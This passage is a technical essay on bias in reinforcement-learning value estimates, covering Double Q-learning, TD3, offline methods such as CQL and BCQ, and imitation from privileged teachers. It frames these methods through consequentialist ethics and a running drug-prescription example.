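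The method can make estimates too low. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each table's estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The maximum of one table's estimates averages 1.20. Table A picks the worse action 24% of the time, so table B's estimate for the action A picks averages 0.76, which is below the best action's value of 1. However, an agent that chose by table A would also receive 0.76 on average.

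Van Hasselt compared Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette. The learner could bet a dollar in any of 170 ways or walk away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the best choice is to walk away, which is worth 0. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on estimated the value of each bet at about $22.65. With step sizes that shrank more slowly, the estimate was about $9.60. Double Q-learning's estimates became accurate much sooner.

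The convergence theorem of Watkins and Dayan applies to this problem, so Q-learning would eventually have valued the bets correctly. But the data were already sufficient for a far better estimate. After 100,000 one-dollar bets on a single number, the average result has a standard error of about two cents, so the $22 error came from how Q-learning processed the data.

Q-learning's overestimates differ from the high values that engineers sometimes give untried actions to encourage exploration. Van Hasselt points out that this deliberate optimism applies to actions the learner has rarely tried, whereas Q-learning still overrated every bet after trying each one 100,000 times.

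Better choices do not always require more accurate estimates. In a small grid where every step before the goal earned −12 or 10 at random, Double Q-learning found clearly better policies than Q-learning. Yet after 10,000 steps, its estimate for the starting square was hardly any closer to the correct value than Q-learning's.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) applied the idea to a large network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DQN already keeps an older copy of itself, called the *target network*, to provide stable targets. In Double DQN, the current network picks the next action and the older copy estimates that action's value.

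The original DQN overestimated values in all 49 games tested. The games are deterministic, so the errors didn't come from random rewards. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, though on Centipede the score fell from 63% to 21%. In Pong, DQN played perfectly even though it slightly overestimated values.

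They also proved that overestimation does not require random errors. If m actions have the same true value and the errors in their estimates add up to zero, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error. With ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is 1/3, which occurs only when nine actions are overestimated by 1/3 and the tenth is underestimated by 3.

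Robots often have a continuous range of actions, such as every possible force on a joint, and the program can't list them all to find a maximum. Instead, it trains a policy to choose actions that a critic rates highly, so the policy gradually moves towards actions the critic overrates. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) measured the overestimation by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes and comparing the actual returns with the critic's estimates, which were clearly too high. Double DQN's remedy hardly helped, because the policy changed so slowly that the current and older networks made nearly the same errors.

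Their own algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. It also updates the policy once for every two critic updates, and adds small random noise to the next action so that the policy can't exploit a narrow spike in a critic's estimates. In a simulation of a four-legged "ant", TD3 earned an average return of 4,185. Without the rule of taking the lower estimate, the return fell to 850. In another task, with a running "half-cheetah", removing the rule made little difference (9,793 without it and 9,533 with it).

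| Method | What picks the next action | What supplies its value in the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | The estimates | The same estimates |
| Double Q-learning | One table | The other table |
| Double DQN | The current network | An older copy |
| TD3 | A policy trained on one critic | The lower of two critics' estimates |

These experiments also help explain why estimates sometimes diverge. Shared weights, bootstrapping and unrepresentative data can together cause divergence, as the example with the single weight w showed, but choosing the maximum can make it worse. In two Atari games, DQN's estimates grew enormously while its scores fell, and Double DQN was much more stable. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation caused the instability. Fujimoto and colleagues found that when they kept the policy fixed, the critic's estimates settled down whether or not it used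 a slowly changing target network. When the policy was learning from the critic at the same time, quickly changing targets made the estimates diverge.

Recent work still treats overestimation as a problem. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy. Each time Double DQN copies the current network into the target network, the two are briefly identical, so the algorithm behaves like ordinary Q-learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, builds on TD3 and keeps its two critics. Other work addresses the opposite error. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021), for example, modifies TD3 because its estimates can be too low.

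The bias also affects how people judge a finished policy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner’s Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, warn that a popular evaluation method makes policies look better than they are, for the same reason that the winner of an auction has often bid too much. The method uses a model fitted to past data to estimate how well a new policy would have done. Their case study is about programs that match refugees to places to live. GRPO's baseline avoids this particular bias because it is a mean, not a maximum.

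### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler, as quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, recommend correcting the estimates by starting from a prior over the options' true values, specifying how accurate the estimates are, and combining the two with Bayes' rule. The agent then ranks the options by their posterior means. This correction requires neither a second set of estimates nor a minimum. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, calls it hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

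If the prior and the errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

m + (x − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

where x is the raw estimate, m is the prior mean, τ² is the prior variance and σ² is the variance of the errors. With a prior mean of 0 and both variances equal to 1, the fraction is one half, so a raw estimate of 2 shrinks to 1.

This is consistent with the raw estimates being unbiased, which means, for example, that estimates of options truly worth 1 average 1. An agent knows an option's estimate but not its true value, and on these assumptions the true values of options with an estimate of 2 average 1. Options worth about 0 are more common than options worth 4, so an estimate of 2 is more often an overestimate than an underestimate.

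The correction removes the expected disappointment if the prior is right. Suppose the true values of ten options come from this prior. The highest raw estimate averages about 2.18, but the option it belongs to is worth 1.09 on average, so halving the estimate gives the right figure. If the agent wrongly uses a prior variance of 4, it shrinks the estimate only to about 1.74, which is still 0.65 too high.

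### Raw estimates as unjustified beliefs

When every option has the same prior and the same error variance, shrinking the estimates leaves the order of the options unchanged. An agent that uses raw estimates then makes the right choice but expects too much from it. Shrinking can change the choice when the agent knows some options better than others.

A comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labeled 50. Each of the other nine labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. All nine boxes contain 45 coins, so someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 5 coins fewer than the box marked 50 holds. If her evidence suggests that such boxes hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, the formula shrinks the 60 to about 49, and she should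 take the box marked 50. With a standard deviation of 10, the formula shrinks the 60 only to 54, and she should take the box marked 60, even though it holds only 45.

Bayes' rule leaves raw estimates unchanged only if the prior is flat, which means that before seeing any data, the agent thinks a drug is as likely to be worth a million as 8. No doctor has evidence for such a prior, so an agent that maximises raw estimates is like the doctor in the first section who was 99% sure of drug B without grounds. Its choices can fall short of the evidence-relative standard even for the patients and diseases it met in training. In Q-learning, repeatedly taking the maximum adds an error that even a flat prior wouldn't justify, as it does in the roulette example.

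### What would be reasonable for a network

A defender of the comparison can reply that every finite agent makes mistakes, including every doctor. Under expectable consequentialism, whether an act is right depends only on what the agent could reasonably expect, and nobody can reasonably expect a network to compute a perfect posterior. As Hooker pointed out about people, finding the best option can take more effort than the improvement is worth.

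This excuses errors whose direction nobody could have foreseen, such as the doctor's estimate of 8 after three lucky recoveries. It is less convincing as an excuse for overestimation, because anyone who understands the algorithm can predict the direction of the error before seeing any data. Overestimation is therefore more like Bob's failure to notice the rotten hamburger, which a little attention would have prevented. A network can't pay that kind of attention unless its designers make it able to, but they can check its estimates and change the algorithm.

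One reasonable requirement is that no known method would give clearly better estimates from the same data for about the same effort. Q-learning's estimates at roulette fail this requirement because Double Q-learning gives better ones. Van Hasselt says that Double Q-learning uses data as efficiently as Q-learning, because the agent can use both tables when it chooses an action. On this view, what counts as reasonable depends on what engineers know, so an engineer in 1992 had a better excuse for those estimates than one in 2026.

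Smith and Winkler's correction is harder to demand, because it needs a prior. Ben-Haim asks where the prior's probabilities are supposed to come from, and a reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* objects that the correction only produces new estimates, which may also be wrong. That's true, but a person who has used a reasonable prior no longer has grounds to expect her estimate to be too high. Some limits on an estimate don't require a detailed prior. Thrun and Schwartz's robot could never earn more than 1, so an estimate of 11 was unreasonable whatever one believed about the obstacle.

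Engineers can also test whether a network is *calibrated*, meaning that when it predicts a return of 10, the returns it gets average about 10. Van Hasselt, Fujimoto and their colleagues ran rough versions of this test when they compared estimated returns with actual ones. But calibration alone is not enough, because a network can be calibrated without using all the relevant evidence. In Jackson's drug case, a network that predicts −45 for every patient given drug B is perfectly calibrated on average, even if it doesn't use a laboratory test in the patients' files.

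An engineer may have good reason to use estimates that are wrong in a predictable direction, as in TD3. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that taking the lower of two critics' estimates can make the values too low, but they prefer this to overestimation because the policy avoids underrated actions, so the error spreads less. However, taking the lower estimate also biases TD3 against actions whose values are uncertain. Suppose one action sends patients to a ward that uses drug D, truly worth 9, and another to a ward that uses drug A, worth 8. If both critics are right about A, but their errors about D are independent with a standard deviation of 4, the lower estimate for D averages about 6.7. TD3 will then tend to send patients to the ward with the worse drug.

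Whether such errors make an agent's acts wrong depends on the version of consequentialism. Expectable consequentialism judges the act, so DQN's inflated estimates in Pong don't make its acts wrong if they still lead to the right moves. Reasonable consequentialism also requires the agent to have reached a reasonable estimate, so DQN could fail that requirement even while playing perfectly. Calibration tests can't settle every case under either view. Running a policy provides returns only for the actions it takes, so the tests miss any actions the agent avoids because it underestimates their returns.

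## Value estimates for actions and states outside the data

Sometimes an estimate is wrong because the data contain no example of the action. In a look-up table, these gaps are visible because the entry for an untried action keeps its initial value. A neural network computes a value for any input, and nothing in its output distinguishes untried actions from those in the data.

This matters most in *offline reinforcement learning*, also called batch reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from fixed data that someone else collected, such as hospital records. Engineers use it where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. The agent can't try actions during training, so it can't find out which of its estimates are wrong.

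### How an untried drug gets a high value

Suppose a hospital's records cover only drug A, which always earned a reward of 8. A tiny network takes two features of each drug as input. Drug A has only the first feature, while a new drug, D, has both. The network's estimate is w₁ for A and w₁ + w₂ for D. Training on the records moves w₁ to 8 but leaves w₂ at its random starting value, because w₂ doesn't affect the estimate for A. If that value is 7, the estimate for D is 15, and an agent that chooses the drug with the highest estimate prescribes D.

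If w₂ had started at −7, the network would have fitted the records equally well and given D a value of 1. Real networks have millions of weights, and training on recorded actions shifts the values of other actions in ways that are hard to trace. But they have the same problem, because many functions fit the data and give different values outside it.

Such errors can go in either direction, but a maximising agent acts on the overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse. If the hospital had twenty untried drugs, each with its own feature and a starting weight equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that none would outrank A is about one in a million. A robot has infinitely many untried actions that its critic might overrate.

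Bootstrapping then spreads the error to actions that the records cover well. Suppose every record begins with admission to a ward, which gives no reward, followed by drug A. Thousands of cases show that admission leads to a return of 8. But Q-learning's target for admission is the highest estimated value among the drugs, so its estimate for admission rises to 15.

A learner that could prescribe D would soon correct its overestimate. If D is poisonous and always earns −20, a tabular estimate with a step size of 0.1 would fall from 15 to 11.5, 8.35 and then 5.5 after three patients, and the learner would return to A. This is why the hot stove effect leaves mainly underestimates. With fixed data, overestimates also go uncorrected, and further training on the same records leaves w₂ at 7.

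### Learning from another agent's experience

Two of TD3's designers helped to show how serious the problem is. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained agents on data that other agents had gathered while controlling Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, the actor-critic algorithm that TD3 modifies, and compared three sets of data:

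- In "final buffer", an agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and the second agent learned from everything the first had experienced.
- In "concurrent", two agents trained side by side for a million steps on identical data, but only one of them chose the actions.
- In "imitation", the second agent learned from a million steps by an agent that was already an expert.

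In all three cases the second agent did much worse than the first, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The concurrent case is the most surprising, because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data. When the active agent overrated an action, it tended to try the action and correct its estimate, whereas the passive agent could correct its mistakes only from the actions the active agent happened to try. In the imitation case, the second agent was trained only on expert behaviour but quickly learned to act differently, because its critic overrated actions that the expert had never taken.

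Fujimoto and colleagues call this *extrapolation error*, meaning that the learner assigns unrealistic values to unseen combinations of state and action. They give three causes. The data may not include the action. There may be too few examples to show how often each result follows. Even with enough examples, training weights each case by how often it occurs in the data, so the network may fit poorly in situations the learner's own policy would lead to.

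They also prove that Q-learning with a table, trained on fixed data, finds the optimal values for an imaginary environment. In that environment, recorded actions have their recorded results, and any unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value. This resembles the card game that Watkins and Dayan used in their proof. If the initial value of D was randomly set to 15, an estimate of 15 is correct in the imaginary environment because taking D there gives a reward of 15.

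Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a second network to imitate the recorded actions. The agent generates several candidate actions from this network, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest value. BCQ matched or outperformed the agent that had supplied the data in every task. In one task, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, and BCQ did much better than that expert. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that existing algorithms did worse on several Atari games than the policy that had produced the data, and that a version of BCQ did better than the other algorithms.

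### Lowering the estimates

BCQ limits what the agent may do. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, changes the values instead. Let a₀ be the action recorded in state s, and y the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Training minimises the average over the records of

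α[ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀)] + ½[Q(s, a₀) − y]²

where the sum covers all actions a, and α here sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the ordinary squared error. The first is the penalty. The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest value in the state, so the penalty is large when some other action has a much higher value than the recorded one.

In the two-weight network, the penalty is α ln(1 + exp w₂), which is about 7α when D is 15 and about 0.05α when D is 5. Training therefore pushes w₂ down strongly until D falls below A, and then more and more weakly, while A stays at 8.

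Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, a lower bound on its true value. A simpler version of the penalty gives a lower bound for each action, but its estimates are further below the truth. The proofs cover tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. For simplicity, Kumar and colleagues also assume that every action appears in the data for every recorded state, which isn't true of drug D.

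In the experiments, CQL helped most when the data mixed good and bad behaviour. Scores were scaled so that an expert gets about 100. On a walking task with a mixture of random and expert data, CQL scored 91.1 and the best earlier method scored 2.7. When the data for the same task came from a single mediocre policy, CQL scored 79.2 and the best earlier method scored 81.3. In a medium-sized maze, CQL reached the goal 61% of the time, while none of the other methods tested ever reached it.

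Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted values with true ones in three sets of Hopper data. They tested TD3's precaution of using the lowest estimate from several critics:

| Data | CQL | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium and expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,000 |
| Mixed | −11 | 15 million | 2,500 |
| Medium | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

Each figure is the predicted value minus the true value. Taking the lowest estimate still gave values that were much too high, whereas CQL's estimates were somewhat too low.

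Another approach measures uncertainty by how much the estimates of several networks differ. Engineers train several copies of a network, called an *ensemble*, from different starting weights. In the hospital example, suppose every copy values A at 8, while half value D at 5 and half at 25. The estimates for D then have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers D to 5 and leaves A at 8, so the agent prescribes A. This works only if the networks' estimates differ where data are lacking. If all the networks share a feature that raises their estimates of D, they can all value it at 15, and the penalty disappears.

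### Offline methods in 2025 and 2026

CQL is no longer among the strongest methods. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares results on twelve standard datasets from simulated robots. CQL averages 61.6, and EDAC, which uses an ensemble of critics, averages 76.0. The best method, VIPO, averages 83.6. It learns a model of the environment and, like most leading methods, penalises uncertainty.

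Ni and colleagues question whether such penalties are necessary. Their method, NEUBAY, trains a hundred models of the environment and treats them as a rough posterior. It picks one model for each simulated episode and trains a policy to earn the highest average return across the models. The policy takes its history as input, so it can learn during deployment which model fits. NEUBAY scores 80.1 on average with no penalty for uncertainty. Adding a moderate penalty hardly changed the average, and a heavy one reduced it to 57.4, though in one task a penalty nearly doubled the score.

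Long imagined episodes prevented much of the overestimation that other methods use penalties to prevent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bootstrapped value at the end of a five-step episode has a weight of 0.95, but after 300 steps its weight is only 0.05, so errors in that value matter much less. NEUBAY stops an episode when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data. With earlier stopping, its value estimates rose sharply and many of its scores fell almost to zero.

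In these comparisons, researchers usually choose settings for each task by testing the finished policies in the real environment, which a hospital with only its records could not do. Ni and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Overestimated values may also no longer be the main obstacle. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) ran over 15,000 training runs, varying the method of learning values separately from the method of deriving a policy from them. On one walking task, a policy that copied recorded actions, with more weight on the valuable ones, scored 99. With the same value function, a policy trained to choose high-value actions while staying near the recorded ones scored 191. Changing how the values were learned raised that score only to 193.

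A policy that acts slightly differently from the people in the records will gradually reach states they never did, even if the environment hasn't changed. Park and colleagues let agents trained offline continue learning by trial and error, and measured how far the agents' actions were from an expert's. They also found that in many tasks, performance improved as the agents acted more like the expert in the states they reached themselves, while their actions in recorded states hardly improved. They therefore advise engineers to collect data from a wide range of states, even if many of the recorded actions are poor.

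This doesn't show that extrapolation error is harmless, because the tested methods already avoid much of it by leaving a policy's untried actions out of the targets they use to learn values. There was also a clear exception in a large maze with rare rewards, where one way of learning values gave scores from 12 to 24 and another gave 0 however the policy was derived.

Work from 2026 focuses on long tasks like this maze. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) reports that learning values from fixed data gets harder as the number of steps grows, because single-step updates accumulate errors. Summing several recorded rewards before bootstrapping requires fewer estimates, but it also counts the results of bad actions in the data. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, multi-step constraints never slow learning down. *Horizon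 Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that treating a long task as a shorter one can make it impossible to identify the best policy. Value learning is therefore still a bottleneck for long tasks, though apparently not for many shorter ones.

### What a doctor could expect of drug D

Calculating expectable value requires probabilities, and the hospital's records contain none for D, so a doctor would have to rely on other evidence. Perhaps a hundred new compounds have been tried for this complaint, and ten earned 20 while the rest earned −5. If she knew nothing more about D, she could reasonably expect 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 from it and prescribe A.

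If she had no evidence of this kind, it would be hard to say which prior was reasonable. But the network's estimate of 15 would still be no better justified than the estimate of 1 it would have produced from a different starting weight. An agent that prescribes D because of the estimate of 15 does not maximise expectable value.

An ensemble comes closer to a prior because it represents several possibilities, but its probabilities depend on how the designers choose the starting weights. In the two-weight network, if the starting values for w₂ are symmetric around zero, a large ensemble's average estimate for D will be about 8, the same as for A. This amounts to assuming that an untried drug is as good as the one doctors already use. That may be sensible for small changes to a robot's movements, but it isn't for new chemicals.

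### Correction or caution

Methods that penalise untried actions are called *pessimistic*. Many of them aim at

max over π of min over m of J(π, m)

where m ranges over the models of the environment that are consistent with the data, and J(π, m) is the expected return of policy π in model m. The Bayesian alternative replaces the minimum with an average weighted by the posterior. The pessimistic agent is therefore trying to maximise a lower bound on its expected return, which is a different aim from maximising the expected return.

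A pessimistic agent avoids options whose probabilities it doesn't know, but it doesn't avoid risk itself. Suppose thousands of records show that drug E earns 20 half the time and 0 otherwise. Because the probabilities are known, E is worth 10 in every plausible model, and the agent will prefer it to A's certain 8.

Pessimism can be read as correcting a bias. The network's estimate of 15 is too high by any reasonable standard, so subtracting a penalty brings it closer to the expectable value. On this reading, the penalty should be just large enough to remove the bias, and there should be no penalty once the estimates are reasonable posterior means.

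The other reading is that the agent dislikes unknown probabilities in themselves. Daniel Ellsberg described this attitude in 1961. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. If they were maximising expected value, they would have to think red and black were each less than 50% likely in the second urn, which is impossible. Ni and colleagues call the Bayesian objective *ambiguity-neutral* because it does not include this preference.

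The two readings disagree when the agent's estimate is already sound. Suppose a careful doctor estimates from her evidence that D has an expectable value of 9, with a standard deviation of 10 that reflects how little she knows. If expectable consequentialism ranks acts by expectable value, it implies that she should prescribe D. A penalty of one standard deviation lowers D's value to −1, so an agent that applies it will prescribe A. Anyone who defends that choice has to give up the probability-weighted sum, as the planner who violated the independence axiom did.

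Engineers mostly seem to have the first reading in mind. Kumar and colleagues introduce CQL as a way to correct overestimation, and researchers who tune a penalty usually keep the setting that earns the highest average return. But a lower bound is more than is needed to remove a bias. Ni and colleagues also suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical, which fits the second reading better, unless the rewards don't reflect how bad an accident would be.

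A pessimistic agent also favours whatever people have been doing. Suppose the records cover only Jackson's drug B, which kills half its patients and is worth −45, and the data don't rule out that an untried drug would kill everyone. The untried drug is worth −100 in the worst case, so the pessimistic agent will keep prescribing drug B. A doctor with any knowledge of medicine would expect almost any other pill to do better for a minor skin complaint.

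Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examined whether pessimism has a general justification. They studied choices between options with at least one recorded result each, and rules that rank options by

average result + c/√n

where n is the number of results for the option. A negative c makes the rule pessimistic, a positive c makes it optimistic, and c = 0 gives a greedy rule that uses plain averages. They measured each rule's *regret*, the average gap between the best option and the one the rule picks. Provided c isn't too large in either direction, all these rules have nearly the best possible worst-case regret. This conflicts with the claim, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) among others, that pessimistic algorithms are the optimal choice.

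The pessimistic and optimistic rules differ in particular cases. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good option has many results, while the optimistic rule needs every bad option to have many results, which is a stricter condition. If chance decides which of ten options have plentiful data, the pessimistic rule has the better guarantee at least 90% of the time. This supports pessimism, but the argument depends on a prior over which options the data cover, so an expected-value maximiser could accept it too.

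Xiao and colleagues also propose a criterion under which pessimism is optimal. It compares a rule's regret with the difficulty of estimating the best option's value from the data. Missing a good option therefore counts less against a rule when the data contain few results for that option, and this is the mistake that pessimistic rules make. Anyone who thinks such mistakes matter as much as others has little reason to accept the criterion.

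### When optimism pays

Learners that gather their own data often use the opposite rule and add a bonus for uncertainty. With a bonus of one standard deviation, D would score 25 instead of 5. If D turns out to be bad, the learner loses a little and lowers its estimate, but if D is good, every later patient benefits. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error can even help such a learner by leading it to try actions it has little data on.

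A bonus is a rough substitute for counting the value of information, which expectable value already includes. Suppose D yields either 12 for every patient or 0 for every patient, with equal probability. For a single patient, D has an expected value of 6, so A is better at 8. With a hundred patients, a doctor can give D to the first and continue with whichever drug is better. Her expected total is 0.5 × 1,200 + 0.5 × 99 × 8 = 996, compared with 800 for prescribing A throughout. Trying D first is better whenever there are more than two patients. An accurate expectation over the whole series is enough to favor this plan, without any optimism about D.

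Ni and colleagues showed this in a task where an agent chose between two options a hundred times. The data covered only the first option, which paid 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. An agent with a heavy penalty always chose the first option, even when the second was much better. Their Bayesian agent tried the second option briefly and then kept to the better one. It did slightly worse than the agent with the penalty when the second option was bad, and much better when it was good.

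The Bayesian agent can do this because its policy depends on its history. A network whose only input is the current patient's file can't base its choice on how the first patient did on D. If the files are all alike, giving everyone D has an expected total of 600 and giving everyone A yields 800, so such a network does best by prescribing A to all hundred patients.

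## When training uses facts the agent cannot see

Training in a simulator can use facts that the finished agent will never observe. Engineers use this *privileged information* to build expert teachers, train critics and compute rewards. It often speeds up learning, but it can also result in the agent's acts being evaluated by the facts rather than by the agent's evidence.

The formula for value works with either. A learner that predicts returns from an input learns the average return given that input. If the input is the hidden state s, it learns V(s), and if the input is the history h, it learns V(h). In Jackson's drug case, the 8 that the doctor can expect and the 10 she could earn if she saw the state come from the same Q-values, weighted by the same posterior:

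max over a of Σ P(s | h) Q(s, a) = 8

Σ P(s | h) max over a of Q(s, a) = 10

The doctor has to choose as in the first line, averaging over the states and then picking a drug. Only someone who sees the state can choose as in the second line, picking the best drug in each state and then averaging. Maximising V(h) is the evidence-relative standard, and maximising V(s) is the fact-relative one.

### Copying a teacher who knows the answer

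Suppose a teacher in the simulator can see which drug will cure each patient. It prescribes B to half of them and C to the other half, and it cures them all. A student network sees only the symptoms, which are the same for everyone, and learns to copy the teacher. Its best imitation is to prescribe B or C at random with equal probability, which earns −45 on average. It never prescribes A, and more demonstrations won't help because none of them includes A. If the right action depends on which drug would actually cure the patient, this student acts rightly half the time, while a doctor who prescribes A never does.

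Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the *imitation gap*. They prove that a student that imitates perfectly learns the average of the teacher's policy over all the states that look the same to the student. This conditional mean of actions can be a bad policy in every state if each action suits a different state. The agent needs to know the value of an action, which is the conditional mean of its returns.

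Their example "Poisoned Doors" closely resembles the drug case. With four doors, the first hides a reward of 1 and opens only with a code that never changes. The other three need no code. One of them hides a reward of 2 and the other two hide −2, and their order changes in every episode. A teacher who knows what is behind the doors always opens the one worth 2. The student learns to open one of the three at random, for an average of −2/3, although it could have earned 1 by learning the code. Reinforcement learning afterwards may not correct this, because the student has to unlearn what it copied and then find the code by chance. If the code has six digits, a random attempt succeeds one time in a million. Weihs and colleagues conclude that, for this task, starting with imitation is worse than starting with nothing.

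Copying also fails when the student needs to look for information. In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with its goal at one end. Suppose each end is ten squares away and the agent can see one square in each direction. Its best plan is to walk toward one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. Until the student sees an end, the teacher's advice is "left" in half the cases and "right" in the other half, so a student that copies it moves at random. It takes 81 steps on average to come within sight of an end and 91 to reach the goal. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) also notes that an expert who sees the full state never demonstrates exploration. Its method adds a prior over the penalty for exploring, so that the student can weigh exploring against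 copying the expert.

Weihs and colleagues' own remedy is for the student to imitate the teacher selectively. They train an extra network to predict the teacher's action from what the student can observe. The student copies the teacher where this prediction is confident and correct, and learns mainly from reward elsewhere. In the drug case, the extra network could predict the teacher's choice between B and C no better than chance, so the student would learn mostly from its own results and could discover A. They also found that students learned better policies from teachers whose observations were closer to their own.

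### Acting as if the uncertainty will soon end

A planner can make a related mistake without any teacher. Finding the best policy for an agent that can't see the state takes a lot of computation, because the agent's posterior may change with every observation. A common shortcut is QMDP, from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. It calculates the optimal action values as if the state were visible, and then averages them over the posterior:

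Q(h, a) = Σ P(s | h) Q*(s, a)

In the original drug case, this gives the right values, 8 for A and −45 for B and C. But in longer problems, Q*(s, a) includes the value of later actions that are chosen as if the agent will know the state from the next step onward.

Suppose the doctor has two more options before she prescribes. She can run a test, which gives a reward of −1 and reveals which drug cures the patient, or she can wait, which gives a reward of −0.5 and reveals nothing. Someone who saw the state would get a reward of 10 on the next step whether the doctor tested or waited.

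| Action | Value under QMDP | Value given the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prescribe A | 8 | 8 |
| Prescribe B or C | −45 | −45 |
| Test | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 + 10 = 9 |
| Wait | −0.5 + 10 = 9.5 | −0.5 + 9 = 8.5 |

Given the doctor's evidence, the best plan is worth 9: test, then prescribe the cure. Waiting only postpones that plan, so it is worth 8.5. But QMDP selects waiting. The doctor knows no more at the next step, so QMDP selects waiting again, and the patient is never treated.

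QMDP misjudges the value of information. Knowing the state is worth 2 to the doctor, so she should accept a loss of up to 2 in expected return to take a test that reveals it. QMDP assigns the test no value because it assumes she will learn the state without it. The method works well when that assumption is roughly true. If a nurse were going to bring the result tomorrow anyway, waiting really would be worth 9.5.

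Even a possibilist, who thinks the professor should accept the review because he can write it, would object to QMDP, because after waiting the doctor still can't pick the right drug except by luck. An exact method must account for what she will know later. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, show how to do this by treating the agent's posterior as the state. A test is then valuable because it moves the posterior from one half to certainty, while waiting leaves it unchanged.

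### Critics that see the hidden state

Giving privileged information to a critic seems safer, since engineers discard the critic before deployment. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a critic on the simulator's full state and a policy on camera images alone. This worked significantly better than giving both networks the same input, and the policies could perform more complex tasks on real robots. But Baisero and Amato (2021) point out in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that each image showed virtually the whole workspace, so hardly anything was hidden from the policy.

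When an important fact is hidden from the agent, a critic that is given only the state can't account for what the agent has learned. Suppose an agent in the drug case usually prescribes A at once, but would prescribe the cure if it had a test result. Its expected return is 8 before a test and 10 after one. Many actor-critic methods score an action by adding the reward to the critic's value for the next step and subtracting its value for the current step. If the critic is given the history, the test scores −1 + 10 − 8 = 1, so training makes testing more common. If the critic is given only which drug cures, its value stays the same, because the test doesn't change which drug cures. The two values cancel, so the test scores −1, while waiting scores −0.5. Training therefore discourages the test even though it would raise the return from 8 to 9.

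Baisero and Amato prove that when a policy depends on the history, V(s) is generally not well-defined. Calculating it requires the probability of each history given the state, but histories of any length can end in the same state, so no such probability exists unless the time step is specified. A critic can still be trained on the data, but its target keeps shifting with the mix of histories in recent episodes. A separate value for each time step would solve this, but Baisero and Amato expect it to be harder to learn. They add that the practical effects vary and needn't be catastrophic.

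They also prove that V(s) is generally biased even where it is well-defined. Suppose half the patients' files contain a correct test result. The agent prescribes the cure when it finds a result and A when it doesn't, so its average return is 9 in both states. The expected return is 10 when the file contains a result and 8 when it doesn't, but a critic that is given only the state estimates 9 in both cases.

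These errors distort training when the program uses the critic's value in place of later rewards. If it instead waits for the full return and uses V(s) only as a baseline, the baseline doesn't change the average update, because the hidden state can affect the agent's choice only through the agent's history.

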